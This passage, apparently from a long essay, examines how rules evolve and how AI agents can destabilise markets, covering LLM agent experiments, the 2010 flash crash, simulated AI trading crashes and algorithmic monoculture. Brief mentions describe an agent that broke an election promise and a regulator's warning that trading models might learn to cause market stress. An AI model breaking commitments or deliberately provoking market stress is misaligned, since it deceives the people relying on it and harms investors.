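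James Buchanan, another economist, concluded more generally in *Beyond Pragmatism*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), that "evolution may produce social dilemma as readily as social paradise." Buchanan thought Hayek had accepted evolution uncritically because Hayek distrusted deliberate reform. Buchanan preferred that people agree on new rules.

A weaker version of Hayek's claim survives these objections. A rule that has lasted for centuries has at least not destroyed the groups that followed it, and people have had time to notice many of its effects and adapt to them. Long survival is therefore a useful test of a rule, even though feuds and cash-only markets also pass it.

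### Why the filter needs time

Even this weaker filter works only if a rule lasts longer than its harms take to appear. If the harms take twenty years and people change the rules every month, they will make 240 changes before they can judge the first. When a harm appears, any one of the 240 or some combination of them could be responsible. If the rules change once a century, people have eighty years to connect the harm with the rule and abandon the rule.

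Selection still operates when rules change often, but it favors rules whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. If a group of buying agents stopped checking new suppliers' references, it would save a little on every order from the first day, while fraudsters might take years to discover the opening. A monthly review would show lower costs, so the group would keep the new rule.

When rules change slowly, bad rules last too. Buchanan's example is pollution. The founders of the American legal order treated some resources as permanently abundant, and property rules failed to keep up when growth and technology made those resources scarce. Richerson and colleagues note that for most of history institutions changed too slowly for people to notice, and they hope evolutionary theory will help societies speed up the process. The right pace depends on how soon a rule's effects appear, so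 changing a rule monthly is reasonable if the effects show within a week but reckless if they take a generation.

### Norms that can change overnight

A developer can change how millions of AI agents behave by updating one model. This makes transmission, one of Hayek's premises, almost perfect, since every copy gets the same update. But it reduces variation, another of his premises, because once all users have switched, nobody remains under the old rule for comparison. Agents built on the same AI model also share its leanings, and in Manning and colleagues' model, a shared leaning erases differences between groups that merely copy.

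Language-model agents can form conventions quickly. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and had each pick a name from a list. Agents scored points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each remembered only its own recent rounds. Populations settled on one name without central direction. Some names won more often than others even where individual agents had shown no preference, and a committed minority could sometimes convert everyone else to a different name. But all the names were equally good in this game, so the agents had no bad rule to weed out.

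Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, came closer to Hayek's process. Agents could give up resources so that others received twice as much. After each generation the richest half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Cooperation grew among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those on Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse and those on GPT-4o worse still. Results also differed between runs of the same model. The experiment had variation, transmission and selection, but it selected rich individuals within a group, and harm that took longer than a generation to appear could not affect who survived.

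### An economy with few instructions

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether economic institutions would appear among agents that had no assigned roles such as buyer or seller. They ran 24 worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and stopped for good when its energy ran out. Agents could earn 14, 22 and 34 units by solving the day's three cybersecurity puzzles. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader. In some worlds the leader was an "allocator" who assigned the puzzles, and in others the leader was a "figurehead" with no power and the software assigned the puzzles at random.

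Zhang and Shang also removed one feature at a time from worlds with an allocator. They left out the instruction to survive, replaced political words with neutral symbols, or made energy a number that nobody needed in order to continue.

| Condition | Worlds | Gifts and other transfers | Loans | Promises of puzzles | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocator | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Figurehead | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
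| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Neutral symbols | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy a mere number | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Agents began lending, helping each other and trading votes for work without anyone telling them to. In one world, a candidate promised a supporter one of the three puzzles. After winning, the candidate gave all three to others and later admitted breaking the promise. In another world with no puzzles, agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything, though a single world is weak evidence.

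The software supplied elections, transfers and paid work, so the conditions were less minimal than they may sound. The models had also learned from human writing what loans and promises are. To that extent the agents started with rules that people had tested over centuries, and we cannot learn from the experiment whether agents would have invented them.

It does show how much such norms depend on the model. When energy became just a number, the fall in transfers came almost entirely from the GPT worlds, and the rise in promises came entirely from the DeepSeek worlds. That comparison had only two worlds per model, so the contrast may not be reliable, but it suggests that changing the model could immediately change a population's customs.

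Forming institutions did not make these agents successful either. In the 12 worlds with an allocator or a figurehead and no other change, the average agent lasted 11 days, while one that did nothing would have lasted 12. The agents' 18,349 model calls used about 1,470 units of energy, but their work produced only 944. Difficult puzzles may explain much of this. Giving the leader real power left fewer puzzles unassigned and shortened the longest periods agents went without work, but it also increased inequality. Every world started afresh, so nothing selected among the institutions that formed, whereas a process like Hayek's would have let the more successful worlds grow or pass on their customs.

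### Testing rules in simulation

One reply is that simulation could select rules much faster. Developers could simulate twenty years of an agent economy in a few days, then repeat the run with a single rule changed, which is impossible with real history. At 23 model calls per agent per day, the rate in the study by Zhang and Shang, simulating 1,000 agents for twenty years would take about 170 million calls. Testing 240 rules would take about 40 billion, which is expensive but conceivable.

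Some harms will also appear sooner in the real world, because agents can trade much more often than people. If a problem emerges after 1,000 deals, a person who makes one deal a week would take about nineteen years to encounter it, but an agent that makes 100 a day would encounter it in ten days.

Other harms arise from gradual changes in people, which cannot be sped up. Buyers who leave bargaining to agents may take many years to lose the skill, and a simulation will include this loss only if its designers thought of it. A rule could also pass a simulation with unrealistic stakes and then fail in practice. In the experiment above, transfers between agents nearly vanished when energy stopped mattering. Simulation is therefore best at rejecting rules whose harms are quick or foreseeable, but slow testing was valuable largely because it caught harms that nobody had foreseen.

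Developers' choice of test also matters, because a test that scores agents one at a time could favour those that gain at others' expense, as happened with the hens. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) shows how to divide the change in average performance of organizations that use both people and AI agents into selection between organizations, selection among the people and among the AI agents inside each one, and interactions between people and agents.

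Developers could also restore some of the missing variation by updating agents in stages and leaving some groups of users under an old rule for years. This would work best for groups whose members deal mainly with one another. Elsewhere, agents under the old rule would keep trading with agents under the new one, so each rule would affect both groups.

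## Speed of adjustment and the 2010 flash crash

It takes time for the effects of a rule change to appear and for news of a price change to reach traders. Anyone who acts again before then may be correcting a mistake that is already gone. This was rarely a problem when people traded by hand, because nobody could trade much faster than news travelled, but software can. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes lost 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen.

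### How corrections can overshoot

Suppose the price of a share differs from its value by a gap *g*, and at each step traders remove a fraction *k* of the last gap they saw. If their information is *d* steps old, then

*g*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*t*) − *k* × *g*(*t* − *d*).

With current information, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − *k*, so the gap shrinks toward zero if *k* is between 0 and 2. *k* must be below 1 if the information is one step old, and below about 0.62 if it is two steps old. For information *d* steps old, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)).

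Let *k* be 0.8, and suppose that news opens a gap of 10 at step 0.

| Information | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step old | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Two steps old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |

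In the last row, traders remove 8 at step 3, which nearly closes the gap. But at the next two steps they are still responding to the old gap of 10, so they remove 8 twice more, leaving the price 14 too low. The swings keep growing, to −32 at step 15 and 45 at step 20. With information one step old, the swings shrink by about a tenth per step.

Acting more often makes the problem worse unless each correction becomes smaller. If news takes a second to arrive, traders who act once a second are one step behind, while those who act ten times a second are ten steps behind, which lowers the limit on *k* from 1 to about 0.15. Corrections also add up across traders, so 100 traders who each remove 0.8% of the gap have the same effect as one who removes 80%.

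### What happened on 6 May 2010

In September 2010, the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account of the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes it. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $50,000.

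Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by early afternoon standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. (The press identified it as Waddell & Reed.) Its selling program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, but this sale took about 20 minutes.

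High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second and seldom holds anything for long, bought some of the contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 net, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Soon they were mostly passing contracts to one another like a "hot potato". Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but bought only about 200 net.

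The selling program treated this volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) pointed out that the program's own sales raised the volume, which made it sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands *m* times within a minute, each sale would lead to 0.09*m* more sales in the next minute, and selling would keep accelerating for *m* above about 11. The regulators added that buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the program's earlier orders. Like the traders in the delay model, the program kept acting before the effects of its last action had appeared.

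The E-mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, then another 1.7% during the 15 seconds of hot-potato trading. Standing orders to buy were down to $58 million. Bryan Durkin, then chief operating officer of the exchange's owner, CME Group, said in his 2011 speech *Flash Crash Conference* that the last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 400 for a blink.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to do so when stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, were at risk of triggering one another. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction at a slightly higher price and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The fund company's program kept selling during the recovery until 2:51.

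A separate crisis in individual shares lasted until about 3:00. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. With so few buyers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40. Sales at half the 2:40 price were not cancelled, so those sellers had to accept the loss.

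### How much the fast traders could hold

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades in more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On all four days, these traders' combined net holding stayed within about 4,000 contracts, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Both amounts were small compared with the 75,000 contracts the fund company was selling.

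The fast traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same statistical relationship between their holdings and price changes as on the previous days, while that relationship changed for slower intermediaries. The fast traders normally bought in the same seconds as prices rose and sold in the same seconds as they fell, so their ordinary behaviour offered little protection against a crash. They also accounted for about a third of trading on the days before, which could make the market seem able to absorb far more selling than it could.

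### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) denied that the fund company's sale was to blame. It noted that the company made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. But hot-potato trading had inflated the total volume, so net sales are a better measure of the company's effect than its share of volume. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, leaving 30,000 for others to absorb. The company sold 35,000 in that time, more than the excess. CME Group's point about the sales made while prices were rising is stronger. If the company could sell 40,000 contracts during the recovery, its earlier sales could have caused a crash only because buyers were scarce at the time.

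In 2015, the authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. CFTC (2015) charged him with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders near the market price on the day of the crash, 20% to 29% of all standing sell orders. It moved them constantly so that almost none would trade. Sarao admitted the scheme and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than prison because he had helped to catch other cheats, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

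Sarao admitted spoofing the market, but this doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He had cancelled the orders by 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examined the standing orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They thought the large sale and the day's unsettled market conditions were enough to explain the crash, but they could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to Sarao's orders by stopping trading.

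In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, points to a broken link between markets. If E-minis become cheaper than a fund that follows the same index, traders normally buy E-minis and sell the fund, so buyers in both markets help to absorb a large sale. This trading broke down shortly before the crash, which left the company selling E-minis dependent on buyers in that market alone. Yueshen estimates that selling this way cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. It may therefore have been one of the crash's main victims as well as a cause.

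### Whether the pause ended the fall

CME Group credits its five-second pause with the recovery, and the timing supports this. The E-mini began to rise as soon as trading resumed, while many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes. But Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been increasingly delayed since the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, as the rules required, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. If traders had left because they could not trust the prices they saw, these labels might have brought them back. They considered this explanation tentative, and allowed that the pause may have been needed for the data problem to clear.

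Both explanations fit the delay model, in which a pause helps if information catches up while nobody acts. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out why prices are falling, but it is plenty for software to update its prices and submit new orders. People could not intervene directly during the fall, but they probably did so through a rule they had written in advance. They used their own judgment later, when the exchanges decided which trades to cancel.

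### Price bands and halts since 2010

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall. The fall on 6 May 2010 did not trigger them because the lowest threshold was 10% and the Dow Jones index fell slightly less. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7%. In June 2010, they began halting individual shares for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes, and later banned stub quotes.

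Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has instead kept each stock's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For large companies' stocks, the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

Durkin warned in 2011 that halting shares one at a time would make it hard to tell what an index was worth. On 24 August 2015, the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some of these funds traded far below the value of their holdings because traders could not price a basket when some of its shares were halted.

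China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, like depositors who fear that their bank will stop paying. A five-second pause gives investors hardly any reason to sell early.

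The US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices continued to fall over the following days. A halt can give buyers time to return, but it cannot prevent a fall when bad news justifies lower prices.

### Batch auctions

Halts respond to a crash that has already begun. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, which are call markets repeated at short intervals, to remove much of the reason for extreme speed. As Aldridge explains, news can make every standing offer out of date at once, and whoever reaches the exchange first can trade at the old price. Firms therefore spend heavily on speed to avoid such losses, although all would save money if none did. In a batch auction, arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. In the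 delay model, batches also stop traders from acting repeatedly on the same old information if the interval is long enough for the latest price to reach everyone.

Batching also delays prices. Taiwan switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, and Aldridge reports that small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and more accurately priced. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. Taiwan's batches had been about five seconds apart, so shorter ones might delay prices less. European regulators reviewed batch auctions that ran alongside continuous markets and found that almost all orders (99.9%) copied their prices from elsewhere, so these auctions depended on the continuous markets to find the right price. None of this evidence shows whether batching prevents crashes.

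### AI agents in a simulated crash

By September 2026, the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts that used AI agents to trade. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In 2026, it warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents that trade alike.

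Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested this danger with three language models. Each model held 300 shares and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. When shown an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company, the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time, and a GPT-5.6 model called Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

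The models also received hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a 2013 message from a hacked news agency account about explosions at the White House. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini often recognized the hoax and sold in 28% of cases, but it sold in 96% of cases when the message said "the President" instead. Gemini had apparently remembered the event rather than judged whether the report was plausible. Luna usually held its shares and replied that the report needed confirmation.

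Wang and Saxena then used these decisions in a simulated market for a thinly traded share worth $100. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below that value. In calm conditions, they used current information and closed about 3% of the gap each second, which is far too little to overshoot. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

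| | Fake headline | Large sale like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents, with exchange price bands | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents, with an automatic freeze on their orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The agents deepened the second crash because they tended to sell when prices fell, which widened the gap that other traders were trying to close. When the agents made decisions every minute, the price fell 35.9%. The price bands never triggered a pause after the fake headline because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

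The freeze worked much better. It blocked new orders from agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond, but it also caused about 0.6 false alarms per calm hour with DeepSeek agents. By contrast, when Wang and Saxena made agents sell automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits. A loss limit should therefore stop an agent from trading without selling its shares.

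The simulation probably overstates how easily a real market would crash. The models could not look for a second source before deciding, and all the agents owned the same share. When agents decided at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs after the headline, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. Deeper markets also took more agents to crash, but one five times as deep crashed every time with 1,500 agents, about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported.

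AI traders can also correct prices too little. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which algorithms learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive trading, so they all traded cautiously. Mispricing would then presumably last longer, even if the market looked calm.

Existing rules require some of the controls that Wang and Saxena recommend. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits, and European firms that use trading algorithms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. But none of the 15 academic designs for AI traders that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. One popular design took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

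### Halts where there is no exchange

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it and its members accept its rules in advance. AI agents that restock shops or book travel deal with thousands of separate businesses, and nobody can pause all of that trade. Pausing only some of it may move the problem to the rest. Durkin noted that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares during the flash crash, orders went to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. If one shop stops selling a scarce product, shopping agents will likewise go to the next shop within seconds.

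The closest substitutes are controls at the points that many transactions must pass through. Payment companies already limit spending and block suspicious purchases, whether a person or an agent is paying. They could also delay payments when orders for a product suddenly reach many times their usual level, though this would cause false alarms when the rush is genuine, as when concert tickets go on sale. Prices would be a poor trigger because shops often leave them unchanged during a rush. Companies that provide AI models could pause every agent that runs on a model, but this would also stop agents that are doing useful work.

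Better records can prevent some overshooting without a halt. If a shop is 10 boxes short, its agent orders 80% of the shortage each day, and deliveries take three days, then an agent that ignores boxes already on the way will leave the shop with about 16 boxes too many within six days. The last row of the earlier table shows this pattern. An agent that subtracted outstanding orders would never overshoot. The 2010 selling program similarly did not check whether buyers had absorbed its earlier sales.

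Stopping an agent can also do harm. A halted share trade leaves both sides with what they had, but an agent stopped while arranging a trip may have paid for the flight but not yet booked the hotel. The halt's designers have to decide which tasks an agent may finish before it stops. They also need a rule for restarting, because if every agent resumed with its old instructions, all the delayed orders would arrive at once. The E-mini market avoided this by letting traders revise their orders during the pause and then matching them in a single auction.

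## Independent judgment and algorithmic monoculture

Trading orders also arrive all at once when many agents draw the same conclusion from the same news. Markets and votes can absorb individual mistakes because people usually make different ones, but AI agents that run on the same or similar models may all make the same mistake. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models.

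### Why many judgments beat one

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two options, each has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2% of the time.

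Averaging numerical estimates works similarly, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If *n* judges make independent errors that average zero and have variance *σ*², the variance of their average is *σ*²/*n*.

Now suppose that any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rσ*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

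*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

An average of *m* independent judges would have variance *σ*²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

so this is the number of independent judges that the group is worth.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

If the errors of a group of judges have a correlation of *r*, their average judgment is never more accurate than that of 1/*r* independent judges, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are about as accurate as three independent ones.

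Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If a thousand agents each overvalue a house by $20,000, their average is also $20,000 too high. Correlation does not reveal this kind of error, because it measures only how judges' errors vary together around their usual level. Judges whose errors have a low correlation can therefore still share the kind of overrating that distorted prices in the two-good market described earlier.

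### Same model, same mistake, same action

Using the same model, making the same mistakes and taking the same action can each happen without the others. Different models, for example, can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models erred together. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

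Agents that use the same model can still act differently. If every employer interviews the applicants whom a shared algorithm scores highest, they all compete for the same few people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that employers who anticipate this competition when choosing whom to interview can do much better, even though they all see the same scores. Agents can also act at different times. The simulated traders seldom crashed the market when they decided at different intervals.

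Agents can also act alike without making a mistake. A thousand shopping agents might correctly identify the cheapest flight and try to book the same 20 seats. More accurate models would not help, because the trouble comes from the agents all acting on the same correct information.

### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant, and chance decides which firm hires first. Each firm can use its own human evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

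Suppose that two of many applicants are strong and worth 100 to a firm, while the rest are worth nothing. The algorithm ranks one of the two strong applicants first 90% of the time, favouring neither, and orders everyone else at random. Its second choice is therefore almost always weak. Human evaluators work the same way but find a strong applicant only 55% of the time, and the two firms' evaluators judge independently. A firm can then expect these average gains:

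| | Rival uses humans | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses humans | 47.4 | 42.6 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 77.6 | 45.0 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, the firm that hires second finds the top applicant gone and hires a weak one. Each firm then averages 45.0, less than the 47.4 each would average if both used human evaluators, who often find different strong applicants.

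The trap arises only if human evaluators succeed between about 52% and 58% of the time. Below that range, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm. Above it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluators. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small, such as 4% with three candidates, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect.

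*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) goes further and argues that critics have exaggerated the danger. It reports that if firms can freely choose between shared and independent tools, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the loss in a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Losing half the value would still be serious, though, and such a bound cannot hold if bad hires do enough damage. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which the best outcome has positive total value but the shared algorithm makes the total negative.

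Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can combine what many people know. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms all used the same noisy estimate of each candidate, each used its own, or all used the average of the separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, and the single estimate did worst. But someone has to collect the separate estimates first, and the errors in those estimates were independent in this simulation. If the errors had been strongly correlated, averaging would have added little.

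### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors.

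Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, while the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of this gap.

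Forecasts may be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, their three forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

Human judgments seem to be more independent than those of models, but the comparisons are imperfect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from other questions. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences. This comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer. However, Kohli's models also made errors together on a test with fixed answers, where nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

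Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared companies, architectures and sizes. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will still both be right on 81% of questions. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

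The questions may partly explain this trend. Weak models give all sorts of wrong answers, but strong models may give only the most plausible ones, so their errors match more often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems. A statistical model that allowed for correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.3%.

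### How similar open-ended answers are

Many tasks that people give AI agents have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to the same question from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos when asked for one about success and wealth.

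Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison because they usually answer different questions. Answers to the same question that expressed different ideas already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison, with the original answers exceeding a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study has a human sample to show whether they make it less often than models do.

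Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people. They gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests, which included finding unusual uses for a fork and listing ten unrelated words. Individual models did at least as well as individual people, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. This remained true when Wenger and Kenett included only one model from each of seven developers.

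### A few suppliers

Companies buy most of their access to language models from a few developers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The sum here is at least 0.277, well above the 0.18 at which American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated. This market is as concentrated as one with at most 3.6 suppliers of equal size.

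Models from different companies may be less varied than they appear. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

More suppliers would help only if their models erred differently. Suppose that two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.9 if they use the same supplier and 0.4 if they do not. With a concentration of 0.28, the average correlation is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54, so any number of agents is equivalent to at most 1.9 independent ones. Dividing the market equally among 100 suppliers would raise that limit only to 2.5. Reducing the correlation between suppliers from 0.4 to 0.1, with market shares unchanged, would raise it to 3.1.

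### People follow one another too

Human judgments are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. People also copy each other. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can produce an *information cascade*, in which people sensibly ignore their own information.

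Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time and can see where earlier diners went, but not what they had heard. If the first two choose restaurant A, the third should go there even with a tip for B, because two tips outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their choices reveal nothing new. If people follow their own tip when the evidence is balanced, a cascade starts as soon as one restaurant is two diners ahead. The chance that everyone ends up at the wrong one is

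0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 16%,

no matter how many diners come. If 101 diners had voted on their tips before going anywhere, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

Cascades weaken the case for using human judgment as a standard, but they are easier to prevent than shared errors between models. People cannot start a cascade if they write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, whereas separating two AI agents does not remove a mistake that both learned in training. Agents that watch each other's choices can also start cascades, and if they share a model, the first two to choose restaurant A may have done so because of the same error.

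### When similarity helps

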